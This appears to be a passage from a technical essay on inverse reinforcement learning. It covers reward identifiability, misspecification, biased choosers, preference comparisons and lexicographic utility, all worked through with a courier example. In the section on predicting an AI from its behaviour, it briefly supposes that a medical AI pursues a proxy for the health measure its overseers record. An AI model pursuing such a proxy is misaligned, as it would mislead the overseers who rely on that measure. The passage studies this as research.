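The part in square brackets is ordinary shaping at γ₂, so it ranks policies as the true reward does. The rest adds a spurious bonus or penalty of (γ₁ − γ₂)Φ(s′) each time the agent enters s′. Since the original behaviour doesn't limit Φ, this error can be as large as we like, however close γ₁ and γ₂ are.

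The courier's three rewards show the effect. The table gives the probability of going from H to D under each reward as the discount factor changes:

| Reward | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.89 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State reward | 77% | 89.8% | 90% | 92% |
| Moving reward | over 99.9% | 91.8% | 90% | 55% |
| Habit reward | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

If the state reward is the true one, a more patient courier goes to the depot slightly more often. An observer who had settled on the moving reward would expect that courier to go there just over half the time.

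### When the transitions change

Shaping on its own survives a change in the transition probabilities, provided that γ stays the same and the reward specifies what each move earns for each possible result. Redistribution does not survive. For a given state and action, let D(s′) be the amount that redistribution adds for each next state s′. Under the original probabilities P₁ its average is zero. Under new probabilities P₂ the average is

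Σ P₂(s′)D(s′) = Σ (P₂(s′) − P₁(s′))D(s′),

which can again be as large as we like unless P₁ and P₂ are identical.

Suppose the tunnel always earns −10 and the rest of the trip is worth the same in every case. While the barrier is closed one time in ten, crossing is better than taking the tunnel under both rewards for the bridge. If the barrier starts to close half the time, the bridge still averages −5 under one reward but −25 under the other, so the tunnel becomes the better choice under the second.

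Skalse and Abate illustrate the problem with an agent on a slippery grid, where an attempt to move right ends up right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work similarly. One reward might give 1 for each of these three results. Another might give −1 for a move straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both rewards reverse the signs for leftward moves and give nothing for moves straight up or down, the agent behaves the same way under either on the slippery grid. Once the ground dries and every move goes where the agent intends, the agent goes right under the first reward and left under the second.

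The habit reward has a soft value of zero in every state, whatever the transitions or discount factor, so an agent that follows it repeats the observed choice probabilities in every environment. If someone rewired the courier's navigation device so that the "go to D" button led home, an agent with the state reward would learn to press the other button, but an agent with the habit reward would still press "go to D" 90 per cent of the time and end up at home.

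### How bad can it get?

To measure how wrong a recovered reward is, we need a distance between rewards. Subtracting one reward from the other does not work, because the size of the difference does not show whether they rank policies the same way. Multiplying a reward by 1,000 changes its values greatly but leaves its ranking of all policies unchanged. Flipping the sign of a tiny reward reverses the ranking, even though the values barely change.

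Skalse and Abate's measure, STARC (standardised reward comparison), first replaces each reward with a standard version that is the same for all rewards differing only by shaping and redistribution. It then rescales each standard version to length 1, to remove differences of scale, and takes half the straight-line distance between the results. If neither reward ranks all policies equally, a distance of 0 means that both give the same policy order, and the maximum distance, 1, means that they give exactly reverse orders.

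The STARC distance between a wrong reward and the true one also limits how much harm the wrong one can do. Suppose someone switches from one policy to another that the wrong reward ranks at least as high. The loss under the true reward, as a share of the gap between its best and worst policies, is at most a fixed multiple of the distance. There is always a switch of this kind that loses at least another fixed multiple of the distance, so the worst loss is small if and only if the distance is small.

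In the worst case for transfer, two rewards that both fit the observed behaviour are at the maximum distance of 1 in the new environment, or as close to 1 as we like. Such pairs exist whatever behaviour the observer saw, and under all three behavioural models. Changing the transition probabilities of a single action in a single state is enough to produce them, and so is any change in the discount factor, as long as the agent's actions make some difference to where it goes.

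The tunnel loan explains why this holds even for a tiny change in γ. Suppose one reward gives the courier 9,000 at the entrance and takes back 10,000 at the exit, while another takes 9,000 at the entrance and returns 10,000 at the exit. At γ = 0.9 neither affects behaviour. At γ = 0.89 the courier values the later 10,000 at 8,900, so the first reward makes the tunnel 100 better and the second makes it 100 worse. Larger loans can outweigh everything else the courier cares about.

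Few people would propose such a reward. The theorem rules out a guarantee over all conceivable rewards, but it does not show that people will end up with one like this. Skalse and Abate note that an observer who favours simple rewards could do better if the true reward is likely to be simple, but they leave a detailed analysis to future work. I think the problem is still a practical one, because the moving and habit rewards are simple too, and both come from standard steps in estimation.

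### Watching the agent in more than one environment

Each environment leaves open a different set of shaped rewards, and the true reward must belong to every set. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments can be enough to determine the reward of a maximum-entropy agent up to an added constant. The agent, or two agents with the same reward, must be observed under different transition probabilities or discount factors. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that identification still fails if one shaping in the first environment and another in the second produce the same shaped reward.

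For the courier, changing the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.5 is enough. Suppose potentials Φ and Ψ produced the same change to every reward:

0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = 0.5Ψ(s′) − Ψ(s).

Comparing moves that start in different places but end in the same one shows that Φ(D) − Φ(H) must equal Ψ(D) − Ψ(H). Comparing moves that start in the same place but end in different ones shows that 0.9 times the first difference must equal 0.5 times the second. Both differences must therefore be zero, so only a constant remains undetermined. In the table, the three rewards lead to clearly different predictions at γ = 0.5, so watching the courier at that discount factor would distinguish them.

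Closing one road on a large map is usually not enough to reveal all shaping of the reward. If the only change is that a certain turn now leads to the market instead of the station, any shaping that gives the two places the same potential has the same effect on both maps, so the observer still cannot detect it. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three environments and to experts who differ only in their discount factors. The constant added to the reward always remains undetermined, because no policy depends on it.

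Environments that differ enough in theory to distinguish two rewards can also be too similar to do so in practice. At γ = 0.89, the courier would go to D 89.8 per cent of the time under the state reward and 90 per cent under the habit reward. Telling these apart reliably would take tens of thousands of observations. Cao and colleagues warn that such cases magnify estimation errors.

Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that observing an optimal agent in suitably chosen environments can reveal its reward, up to a scaling factor and an added constant, if that reward depends only on the state.

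An observer can use a deadline instead of a second environment. In the last hour before the courier retires, no choice affects any later reward, so the log odds depend only on the immediate rewards. Under the state reward, the courier would choose H or D with equal probability. Under the habit reward, it would choose D 90 per cent of the time, and under the moving reward, a courier at H would almost certainly leave. The observer can then use earlier choices to work out the effect of future rewards. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions for this method: the reward for each move must stay the same over time, the observer must know the reward at the end, and the agent must be able to reach every state and divide its time among the states in enough different ways. Two moves are enough for a courier who starts at home.

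All these methods assume that the reward stays the same when the environment changes. If a courier cares about different things on a wet day, comparing the courier's choices on wet and dry days will not reveal one reward that applies to both.

### Fixing the reward of one action

The economists' normalisation, in which doing nothing earns zero, works because it supplies one fact per state, which is exactly the number that behaviour leaves open. Kang calls an action of known reward an anchor action and attributes the approach to Magnac and Thesmar. With β = 1 and an anchor action a₀, the values must satisfy

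V(s) = R(s, a₀) − ln π(a₀ | s) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a₀)V(s′).

V is the only unknown in the equation, which has a single solution. The rewards of the other actions then follow from Cao and colleagues' formula.

Suppose the observer assumes staying put earns zero. The courier stays at H 10 per cent of the time, so V(H) = 2.30 + 0.9V(H), which gives 23.0. The courier stays at D 90 per cent of the time, so V(D) = 0.105 + 0.9V(D), which gives 1.05. The reward for moving from H to D is then −0.105 + 23.0 − 0.9 × 1.05, or about 22.

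The calculation gives an answer whether or not the anchor is right. If the courier earns 2.44 for each hour at the depot, staying there is not worth zero, and the moving reward leads to the bad prediction of 55 per cent at γ = 0.99. Only outside evidence, such as a pay slip, can show whether the courier earns nothing while waiting.

### Choices under uncertainty

An optimal chooser can reveal the strength of a preference if the choices involve enough uncertainty. Laidlaw and Russell's *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies single decisions with two options, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who isn't having a heart attack, and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who is. If the probability of a heart attack is q, treating has an expected loss of (1 − q)c and not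 treating has an expected loss of q(1 − c), so treating is at least as good whenever q ≥ c.

If every test were perfect, q would always be 0 or 1, and doctors with any c between 0 and 1 would make the same decisions, so the observer could learn nothing about c. With imperfect tests, a doctor who treats patients at q = 0.3 but not at q = 0.2 must have a c between these values. If c is 0.25, the doctor regards a missed heart attack as three times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

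The number of decisions needed is proportional to 1/(pε), where ε is the desired precision and p measures how common cases near the threshold are. The observer therefore needs twice as many decisions to halve the error, or if borderline patients are half as common. Laidlaw and Russell also show that an observer can sometimes recover c from the decisions of a doctor who does not use the best possible rule, for example because the doctor ignores some test results. Under an extra smoothness condition, this works even if the observer doesn't know which results the doctor ignores.

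The same idea would help with the four routes, where the optimality model showed only that the courier's weight on safety, w, was above 20. Suppose the injury rate on route C varies from day to day and the courier knows the current figure. C is 20 minutes faster than A, so a courier with w = 25 takes it as long as it adds fewer than 0.8 injuries per 10,000 trips. The observer can find w by noting the injury rate at which the courier switches routes.

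The inference depends on knowing the agent's beliefs, since a doctor who treats at q = 0.2 may believe the probability is 0.4. Laidlaw and Russell prove their findings only for single decisions, though they expect them to carry over to decisions that unfold over time.

### Choosing which environments to watch

Demonstrations can be expensive, so it helps to know which environments to collect them in. A robotics laboratory, for instance, can easily change an object's weight or friction but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) developed a method for choosing these environments from a fixed list.

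The method first goes through the whole list of environments in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward. It then calculates how much small changes in the reward would alter the expert's policy in each environment. If a change would not alter the policy in an environment, as with shaping, demonstrations in that environment cannot reveal it. The method takes its next demonstrations from the environment most informative about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain, updates its estimate and repeats. By the same reasoning, someone who had already watched the courier at γ = 0.9 would next choose γ = 0.5 over γ = 0.89.

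Villin and colleagues prove that, after this warm-up, the worst loss from using the estimated reward in any environment on the list shrinks roughly as 1/n, where n is the number of rounds of demonstrations. The length of the list doesn't affect this rate, but it does affect their bound on the length of the warm-up. In their experiments a much shorter warm-up was enough, and at best the method needed a fifth as many demonstrations as the alternatives to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

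The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert follows the maximum-entropy model with a known β. Even then, if none of the listed environments reveals some part of the reward, an error can remain in a new environment where that part matters, however many demonstrations the expert gives.

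## When the assumption about the chooser is wrong

Watching an agent in several environments, or fixing the reward of one action, can narrow down its reward only if the observer already has the right behavioural model. An observer who doubts the model has to infer both what the agent wants and how it turns its wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) showed that behaviour alone cannot determine both.

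### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns a reward into a policy a planner. It contains all of the agent's skill, ignorance and bias. The observer sees only the policy and looks for a planner and a reward that would produce it together. Several pairs fit the courier's original three days, when the courier took B from all four routes, then A with B closed, then C with A and B closed:

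- a planner that always takes the best route, with a reward that ranks the routes B, A, C, D
- a planner that always takes the worst route, with a reward that ranks them D, C, A, B
- a planner that ignores the reward and follows a fixed list (B if it is open, otherwise A, otherwise C), with a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes whatever pays most at once, with a reward of 1 for each thing the courier actually does and 0 for anything else.

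The planner with the fixed list would behave the same way under any other reward, including one that rewards crashing. So any reward is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

More environments reduce the ambiguity from potential shaping, but they don't help here. The fixed list and the other pairs can all be extended to cover each new environment. Even someone who could predict everything the courier will do would not know whether the courier was pursuing safety or failing to pursue danger.

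Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to a helper who wants to act on the agent's behalf. Whatever policy the helper follows, there is a reward under which it falls short of the best policy by at least half the largest shortfall possible for any policy and reward. The helper cannot rule out that reward, because every reward fits the agent's behaviour.

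### Why simplicity does not pick the right pair

One natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. Suppose we have the shortest program for any planner and reward that fit the behaviour:

1. Running the planner on the reward gives the policy, so a program for the policy need be only slightly longer.
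2. A few more lines turn the policy into a degenerate pair, such as "ignore the reward and follow this policy" or "get 1 for following this policy".
3. The degenerate pairs are therefore always within a few lines of the simplest explanation.

A similar argument applies to the true pair. If we reverse the sign of the reward and make the planner reverse it back, the behaviour stays the same and the program needs hardly any extra code. So we cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could invent one in which a single symbol stands for the true pair. But ordinary languages need very little code to change a sign or search for a maximum.

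Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, though they don't prove it, that the true pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones because it must record the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A program for the policy needs only the resulting choices, but a program for the true pair must also record how much of each choice came from bias and how much from taste. People disagree about how to separate the two. In one study, American and Indian participants gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

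This second claim is open to doubt. The shortest description of what people do might be a description of their goals and ways of thinking, much as the shortest description of a chess program's moves may be the program itself. The true pair would then be about as simple as the degenerate ones, or a few lines simpler. But such a small difference could disappear in another programming language, and the pair with reversed signs would still be about equally simple.

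### How far modest assumptions go

People constantly infer each other's preferences and often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about likely rewards and reasonable behaviour that did not come from observation alone.

Two modest assumptions rule out some wrong explanations of the courier's choices, but not all of them. Assuming that people do better than chance by their own standards rules out the courier who always takes the worst route, and assuming that people want something rules out the zero reward. Neither rules out the pair that rewards the courier for each actual choice. That pair even looks perfectly rational, because it treats every slip as exactly what the courier wanted. An observer who simply favours rational planners will pick it, so a useful assumption also has to identify some actions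 as mistakes.

The observer can assume that the agent takes a best action more often than any worse one, and so treat rarer actions as mistakes without knowing what causes them. Skalse and Abate (2023) proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that this assumption is enough to recover the optimal policies. The assumption is reasonable for random slips, but it fails when people make the same mistake most of the time. If a beginner falls into the same chess trap in most games, for example, the observer would wrongly infer that the beginner wants to lose.

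### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Human data differs detectably from data generated by the standard behavioural models. Skalse and Abate worked out which departures from these models are harmless. They suppose that an observer with unlimited data uses one behavioural model while the agent follows another rule, and ask whether the inferred reward still gives the right optimal policies, or the right ranking of all policies.

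| Observer's model | Errors that keep the optimal policies right | Errors that keep the whole policy order right |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational (softmax over Q*) | Any rule that makes the best actions the most likely | A wrong β only |
| Maximum causal entropy | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong β only |

The noisy courier with w = 40 took route D on 0.2 per cent of days. An observer who assumes optimality would have to conclude that all the routes, even D, tie for best.

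The Boltzmann-rational model is more robust because it assigns the highest Q-value to the most frequent action. If that action is the best, the inferred reward has the right optimal policies, but the rest of the order can still be wrong. Suppose a courier takes the best route, B, on 91 per cent of days and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. The observer correctly puts B first but concludes that A, C and D are equally good. If B closes, software built on this reward would rank A no higher than the most dangerous route.

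A wrong β does not change the policy order because it only rescales the reward. This holds only if the scale is free, so it does not apply to an observer who fixes the value of a minute in advance. The theorem also does not cover a courier whose β varies from state to state, such as one who chooses carefully at home and carelessly at the depot.

Even confusing the two standard noise models can reverse a conclusion. Suppose the courier's move from home to the depot is permanent, the depot is better by 0.5 an hour, and the courier follows the maximum-entropy policy with γ = 0.9 and β = 1. The courier then leaves home only about 42 per cent of the time, because staying keeps more choices open. An observer who assumes softmax over Q* infers that the depot is worse than home by 0.04 an hour, and would advise the courier never to leave.

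### Small errors and worst cases

These results concern exact agreement. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proved that an observer with nearly the right discount factor γ or transition probabilities is not guaranteed to infer nearly the right policy order, as Skalse and Abate had expected in 2023 that it would. However small the error in either, none of the three standard models can guarantee that the inferred and true rewards are less than 0.5 apart in STARC distance, which is about how far apart two unrelated rewards typically are.

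The tunnel loans show why, since they have no effect at γ = 0.9 but distort the courier's choices at γ = 0.89. If the courier discounts at 0.89 and the observer assumes 0.9, the observer may infer a reward that contains such a loan, because the loan would not change the behaviour the observer predicts. This matters in practice because γ is hard to measure, and published estimates of people's discount rates vary widely.

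But the worst case may not be typical. Suppose that, in the earlier example where the courier moves freely between home and the depot, the observer knows that the reward depends only on where the courier is. Assuming γ = 0.8 instead of 0.9 then changes the inferred difference in reward between the two places from 2.44 to 2.75, but the ranking of policies stays the same. Skalse and Abate confirm that restricting the possible rewards can remove some of the counterexamples. For instance, if the reward cannot depend on where an action leads, it cannot be redistributed between outcomes. But the observer must be sure that the true reward satisfies the restriction.

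A third result concerns small errors in the policy itself, which can come from a slightly wrong behavioural model or from limited data. Suppose one courier slightly prefers B to A and another slightly prefers A to B. The first might take B on 50.1 per cent of days and the second on 49.9 per cent. Their behaviour is almost the same, but their preferences are exactly opposite, so the STARC distance between them is 1, the maximum. Skalse and Abate prove that similar pairs exist for every behavioural model in which a small change to the reward changes the policy only slightly, which includes both standard noise models.

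They acknowledge that their basic proof relies on rewards very close to zero, which real agents are unlikely to have. But excluding small rewards does not solve the problem, because adding a large loan that affects no choice makes the rewards large while the preferences stay weak. It would help to assume that the preferences are neither negligible nor so strong that the agent almost never errs. For a Boltzmann-rational agent with known β, small enough errors in the policy then lead to only small errors in the inferred order.

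Joey Hong, Kush Bhatia and Anca Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in 2022. They too constructed small biases that cause arbitrarily large errors, but they found conditions under which the error in the inferred reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model of the human. Skalse and Abate object that the analysis assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems lack. Many of the results also require strong log-concavity, a technical condition, and Hong and colleagues leave open how often it holds. They measure error by subtracting one reward from the other, which has the flaws that the STARC distance avoids.

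### Inconsistent and mistaken agents

An observer who knows which biases affect people's choices can build those biases into the behavioural model. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015). One of the biases they modelled is hyperbolic discounting, which can lead people to abandon a plan when a temptation gets close.

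Suppose a courier counts a reward t steps away at 1/(1 + t) of its full value. The full value is 11 for lunch at a vegetarian café and 5 for a doughnut. The café is six steps away, and the direct road passes a doughnut shop after four. Another branch of the doughnut shop is three steps away in a different direction. At the start, the café is worth 11/7 = 1.57 and a doughnut from the nearer branch is worth 5/4 = 1.25, so the courier sets off for the café. When the courier reaches the shop on the road, a doughnut there is worth 5 and the café, now two steps away, is worth 11/3 = 3.67, so the courier stops for a doughnut.

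This courier is naive, meaning they don't foresee their change of mind. A sophisticated courier expects the temptation and avoids it by taking a back road to the café. Even if the back road is a step longer, the café is worth 11/8 ≈ 1.38 at the start, still more than the nearer doughnut.

An observer who assumes steady discounting will struggle to explain the naive courier's route. Someone who wanted a doughnut all along would have gone to the nearer branch, and someone who wanted the café would have kept walking. If the courier keeps stopping at the shop on the way every day, the Boltzmann-rational model has to treat each stop as the same mistake or infer a special liking for that shop. A model with hyperbolic discounting can explain the route with an ordinary taste for both foods.

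Evans and colleagues also model false beliefs, and infer beliefs, biases and preferences together. When they gave people the same observations as their model, the people also explained the choices by systematic departures from optimal behaviour.

False beliefs can be hard to separate from tastes. The earlier estimate of w = 40 was based partly on a courier who chose A over C 88 per cent of the time. If that courier wrongly believes that C causes three injuries per 10,000 trips instead of two, the same choices imply w = 20, and we can't tell from the choices alone which estimate is right.

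A chooser's bias can help an observer infer its preferences if the observer knows what the bias is. Lawrence Chan, Andrew Critch and Anca Dragan compared rational and biased behaviour in *Human irrationality* (2021), giving the observer the correct model in each case. In all three of their environments, some types and amounts of bias led to better inferences than rational behaviour did. They also proved that some biases can be arbitrarily more informative than rationality.

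Behaviour is informative about an agent's reward only if a different reward would have changed it. Suppose a courier gets 10 for reaching the depot, and may or may not enjoy a café on the way. Stopping at the café is worth at most 1 and means missing the depot. A rational courier goes to the depot in either case, so we can't tell whether they enjoy the café. A courier who looks only one step ahead stops exactly when they enjoy the café, so we can infer this taste from their choice. But we can't infer the value of the depot, because it doesn't affect what this courier does.

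The advantage disappears if the observer is wrong about the chooser's bias. According to Skalse and Abate, Chan and colleagues found that wrong models of the chooser could cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that the errors shrank as the models improved.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tested in 2019 whether an observer could learn the bias from data instead. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner of simulated agents. They needed an extra assumption, because an observer cannot separate the planner from the reward using behaviour alone. In one version, the observer knew the true reward in some tasks. In the other, the network began as a near-optimal planner and was then adjusted to fit the agent's behaviour. Learning the planner could give better results than assuming the wrong bias. However, the network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this worsened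 the results much more than learning the planner improved them.

### Wrong choice sets

An observer can know exactly how the agent chooses but be wrong about which options it has. Suppose the courier takes B over A on 73 per cent of days when both are open, but roadworks that the observer doesn't know about close B on half of all days. The courier then takes A on 63.5 per cent of all days. A and B are equally safe and A is ten minutes slower, so the observer concludes that the courier likes long trips.

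Rachel Freedman, Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan classified errors of this kind in 2020. Some neither helped nor harmed the inference on average, while others led a robot to believe the opposite of the truth, as in this example. Overlooking an option that the agent had and rejected is usually less serious, because under the optimality model the observer misses a preference but doesn't infer a false one.

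The problem is likely to be common when robots learn from demonstrations. A person guiding a robot arm can make only some of the movements the arm is capable of. If the robot assumes the person could have chosen any movement the arm can make, it will mistake physical limits for preferences.

### Comparing clips by regret

Developers sometimes ask people to compare short clips of an agent's behaviour. They usually model these comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, using each clip's total reward as its utility. Suppose the courier gets a reward of −1 for each minute, and two three-minute clips both start with the courier five minutes' drive from the depot. The courier drives towards the depot in one clip and directly away from it in the other. Both clips have a total reward of −3, so the model predicts that people will be evenly split.

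W. Bradley Knox and colleagues proposed in *Models of Human Preference for Learning Reward Functions* that people instead compare regret, which measures how far each clip falls short of optimal behaviour from the same start. The first courier has used three minutes and needs two more. That total of five is the best possible, so the regret is 0. The second has used three minutes and needs eight more, for a total of eleven, so the regret is 6.

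Knox and colleagues found that regret predicted people's preferences better than reward totals did. They also proved that unlimited comparisons based on regret identify a reward equivalent to the true one, whereas comparisons based on reward totals fail to do so in several settings.

If people judge by regret but the developer assumes they judge by totals, the algorithm learns the wrong quantity. In the example, it would learn 0 for each minute towards the depot and −2 for each minute away. These values are the optimal advantage, the difference between an action's Q-value and the best Q-value available. In a later paper, Knox and colleagues found that the mistake does little harm if developers avoid one pitfall. But the optimal advantage depends on the environment as well as the reward, so if the depot moved, an agent using the learned values would still head for the old location.

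Regret also depends on what the judge expects to happen after each clip, so false beliefs can distort the comparisons. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024) proposes a model that can separate goals from beliefs. The model assumes that people judge a clip by the reward in it plus the reward they expect after it ends.

### Predicting an agent whose beliefs are unknown

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict its choices in a new situation without knowing its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculated how much past behaviour can reveal when those beliefs are unknown. They assumed an AI system maximises a known utility according to its own model of cause and effect. They also assumed the system is grounded, meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in the environment where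 it learned.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1 to maximise the share of patients who do well. About 40 per cent of patients naturally have a certain blood pressure. All of these patients would do well on treatment 1, and half would do well on treatment 0. The hospital then wants to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at that level.

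The observer doesn't know how the AI expects the other 60 per cent to respond, because nobody fixed their blood pressure during training. The AI may believe that all of them would do well on a given treatment, or that none would, so it could expect a success rate of 40 to 100 per cent for treatment 1 and 20 to 80 per cent for treatment 0. Treatment 1's expected advantage could be anywhere from −40 to 80 percentage points, so the observer cannot rule out either choice. With the same success rates, the observer could rule out treatment 0 only if more than two-thirds of patients naturally had that blood pressure.

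Bellot and colleagues prove that these limits are exact, so no other analysis of the same data could narrow them, but observing a system that is grounded in several environments can. The limits widen if the system is only approximately grounded. In the example, allowing its beliefs to differ from the true probabilities by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance) lowers the bound from −0.4 to −0.55. If the system learns that something about the patients has changed but not how, its past behaviour doesn't rule out any decision.

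Behaviour reveals even less about whether the AI considers its decisions fair. Bellot and colleagues call a decision fair, from the AI's point of view, if the AI expects the same utility for a person as it would if that person had belonged to a different group, such as another race or gender. They prove that any observed behaviour is compatible both with the AI believing its decisions are fair in this sense and with it believing they are far from fair.

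The calculation for the medical AI also assumes that the AI values the measure of health that the observer records. It may instead have learned to pursue a proxy, something that usually accompanies good health. If the proxy is present in at least 90 per cent of cases where the recorded measure is good, the bound of −0.4 falls to −0.64. If the observer assumes no connection between the two, the bound falls to −1, the lowest possible value, and past behaviour no longer constrains the prediction.

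## Orderings that no single number can represent

Every method so far infers a utility function or a reward, so it assumes that one number per option can represent what the agent wants. A courier who puts safety strictly first may violate this assumption, even if the observer knows exactly how the courier chooses. Whether the courier violates it depends on which options exist, and on whether the numbers only have to rank routes or their averages also have to rank gambles and policies.

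### Sure options

With finitely many routes, a weighted sum can always represent the ordering, as it did for the courier's four. Any weight on injuries works if it exceeds the largest difference in minutes divided by the smallest difference in injury rates, which is 30 for those routes. *Models in Microeconomic Theory* (Osborne and Rubinstein, 2023) gives the example of a cinema with 40 rows of 50 seats. A visitor wants to sit as far back as possible and, within a row, as far to the left as possible. The utility function 50 × row − column + 1 represents this ranking, because moving back one row adds 50, while moving right within a row subtracts at most 49.

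Now suppose injury rates are whole numbers per 10,000 trips, but a trip can take any length of time. Every fixed weight w then fails. The safety-first courier prefers a route with one injury that takes w + 11 minutes to a route with two injuries that takes 10 minutes, but the weighted sum ranks them the other way round. A different formula succeeds:

utility = −injuries − minutes / (1 + minutes)

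The fraction approaches 1 as the trip gets longer but never reaches it, so no delay can outweigh one extra injury. The formula has no fixed exchange rate between minutes and injuries. The first minute of a trip counts half as much as an injury, and the hundredth counts about a ten-thousandth as much.

This formula fails if injury rates can differ by less than 1, but another utility function may still exist. Dean's *Utility Maximization 2* shows how to construct one for any options we can put in a list, even an endless one. We go through the list and give each option a number that puts it in the right place among the options already numbered. This is always possible because there is another number between any two numbers. All routes whose injury rates and times have finitely many decimal places fit in such a list, so a utility function exists for any options described by actual measurements.

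If injury rates and times can be any real numbers, no utility function represents the safety-first ranking. Osborne and Rubinstein trace this result to a footnote by the economist Gérard Debreu in 1954. The proof supposes that there is such a function, u, and derives a contradiction:

1. At each injury rate r, the courier prefers a 10-minute route to a 20-minute one. So u(r, 10) is greater than u(r, 20), and there is an interval between them.
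2. Every interval contains a rational number, meaning a fraction of two whole numbers. Pick one for each injury rate.
3. If r is lower than s, the courier prefers even the slow route at r to the fast route at s. The interval for r therefore lies entirely above the interval for s, so their rational numbers are different.
4. Every injury rate now has its own rational number. But we can list all the rational numbers, and Georg Cantor proved that no list can contain every real number in a range. So u cannot exist.

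The proof uses only two travel times, so travel times don't have to be continuous. But it requires uncountably many injury rates (more than even an infinite list could hold), as *On the Representability of a Class of Lexicographic Preferences* (Banerjee, 2018) makes explicit. The proof therefore doesn't apply when injury rates are whole numbers.

The result also depends on using real numbers. Rizza constructs simple utility functions for the same kind of ordering in larger number systems. In such a system, −injuries − ε × minutes would represent the ordering, where ε is positive but smaller than every positive real number.

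### Gambles

Risk causes a problem even with three outcomes: a fast and safe trip, a slow and safe trip, and an injury. The numbers 1, 0 and −1 rank the outcomes correctly. But expected utility also has to rank gambles, by averaging the utilities of their outcomes.

Set the slow, safe trip at 0 and the fast, safe trip at 1, and let x be the utility of an injury. A courier who refuses a 1 per cent risk of injury for the sake of speed must have

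0.99 × 1 + 0.01x < 0, so x < −99.

Refusing a risk of 0.01 per cent requires x to be below −9,999, and refusing one in a million requires it to be below −999,999. The safety-first courier refuses every such risk, however small, so no number is low enough.

If any two gambles on offer have injury risks that are either equal or at least 0.01 percentage points apart, a utility of −10,000 for injury reproduces all the courier's choices. Over all possible gambles, Debreu's proof applies again, with the probability of injury in place of the injury rate. So no utility function can represent the courier's ranking of all gambles, even one that doesn't average over outcomes.

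In 1947, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the exact conditions under which expected utility can represent an agent's ranking of gambles. The ranking must satisfy four axioms, which are completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportion, doesn't change which of the two is better. Continuity means that if gamble p is at least as good as q, and q is at least as good as r, some mixture of p and r is exactly as good as q.

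Their theorem says that a ranking satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose average ranks the gambles the same way. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit. Continuity makes it possible to measure cardinal utility with gambles, since the observer has to find a mixture that the agent likes exactly as much as the middle option.

The safety-first courier's ordering satisfies the first three axioms. For example, adding the same 1 per cent risk of injury to a fast and a slow trip leaves the fast one better, as independence requires. But the ordering violates continuity, because no mixture of a fast, safe trip and an injury is exactly as good as a slow, safe trip. The mixture is worse if it includes any chance of injury and better if it includes none.

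Few people are this strict, since anyone who crosses a busy road to save a minute accepts some risk for speed. Continuity is therefore a reasonable assumption about most commuters, but less clearly so about a machine built to put safety first.

### Utilities with more than one component

Melvin Hausner worked out what happens without continuity, in a chapter that starts three pages after Debreu's footnote in the same 1954 book. If a ranking of gambles over finitely many outcomes satisfies the other three axioms, we can give each outcome a list of numbers, called a vector. The agent ranks gambles by their average vectors, comparing the first components and moving on to the next only if these are equal. For the courier, two components are enough:

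| Option | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|
| Fast and safe | 0 | 1 |
| Slow and safe | 0 | 0 |
| Injury | −1 | 0 |
| Fast, with a 1% risk of injury | −0.01 | 0.99 |

The risky trip loses to the slow, safe one on the first component, so its advantage on the second doesn't count.

These vectors are less fixed than ordinary utilities. As with ordinary utilities, we can change the zero points and units, but we can also add any multiple of the first component to the second. Adding five times the first component changes the vector for injury to (−1, −5) without changing any choice. So even a complete record of choices between gambles would not determine the second component for injury.

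Hausner's theorem leaves open how many components an agent needs. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) gives a simple condition for exactly two. Under its safety-first axiom, one outcome is so bad that any gamble with a chance of it is worse than any gamble without it. If continuity still holds among the safe outcomes, and the agent isn't indifferent between all of them, two components are enough, as in the courier's table. *Elementary non-Archimedean utility theory* had already proved a similar result for rankings that are continuous only within a limited set of options.

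Shakerinava and colleagues also extend Hausner's theorem to behaviour over time. They add an axiom called memorylessness, which says that past events don't affect how the agent ranks possible futures, except that some events end everything the agent cares about. The utility of an event e followed by a sequence τ is then

u(e, τ) = r(e) + Γ(e)u(τ).

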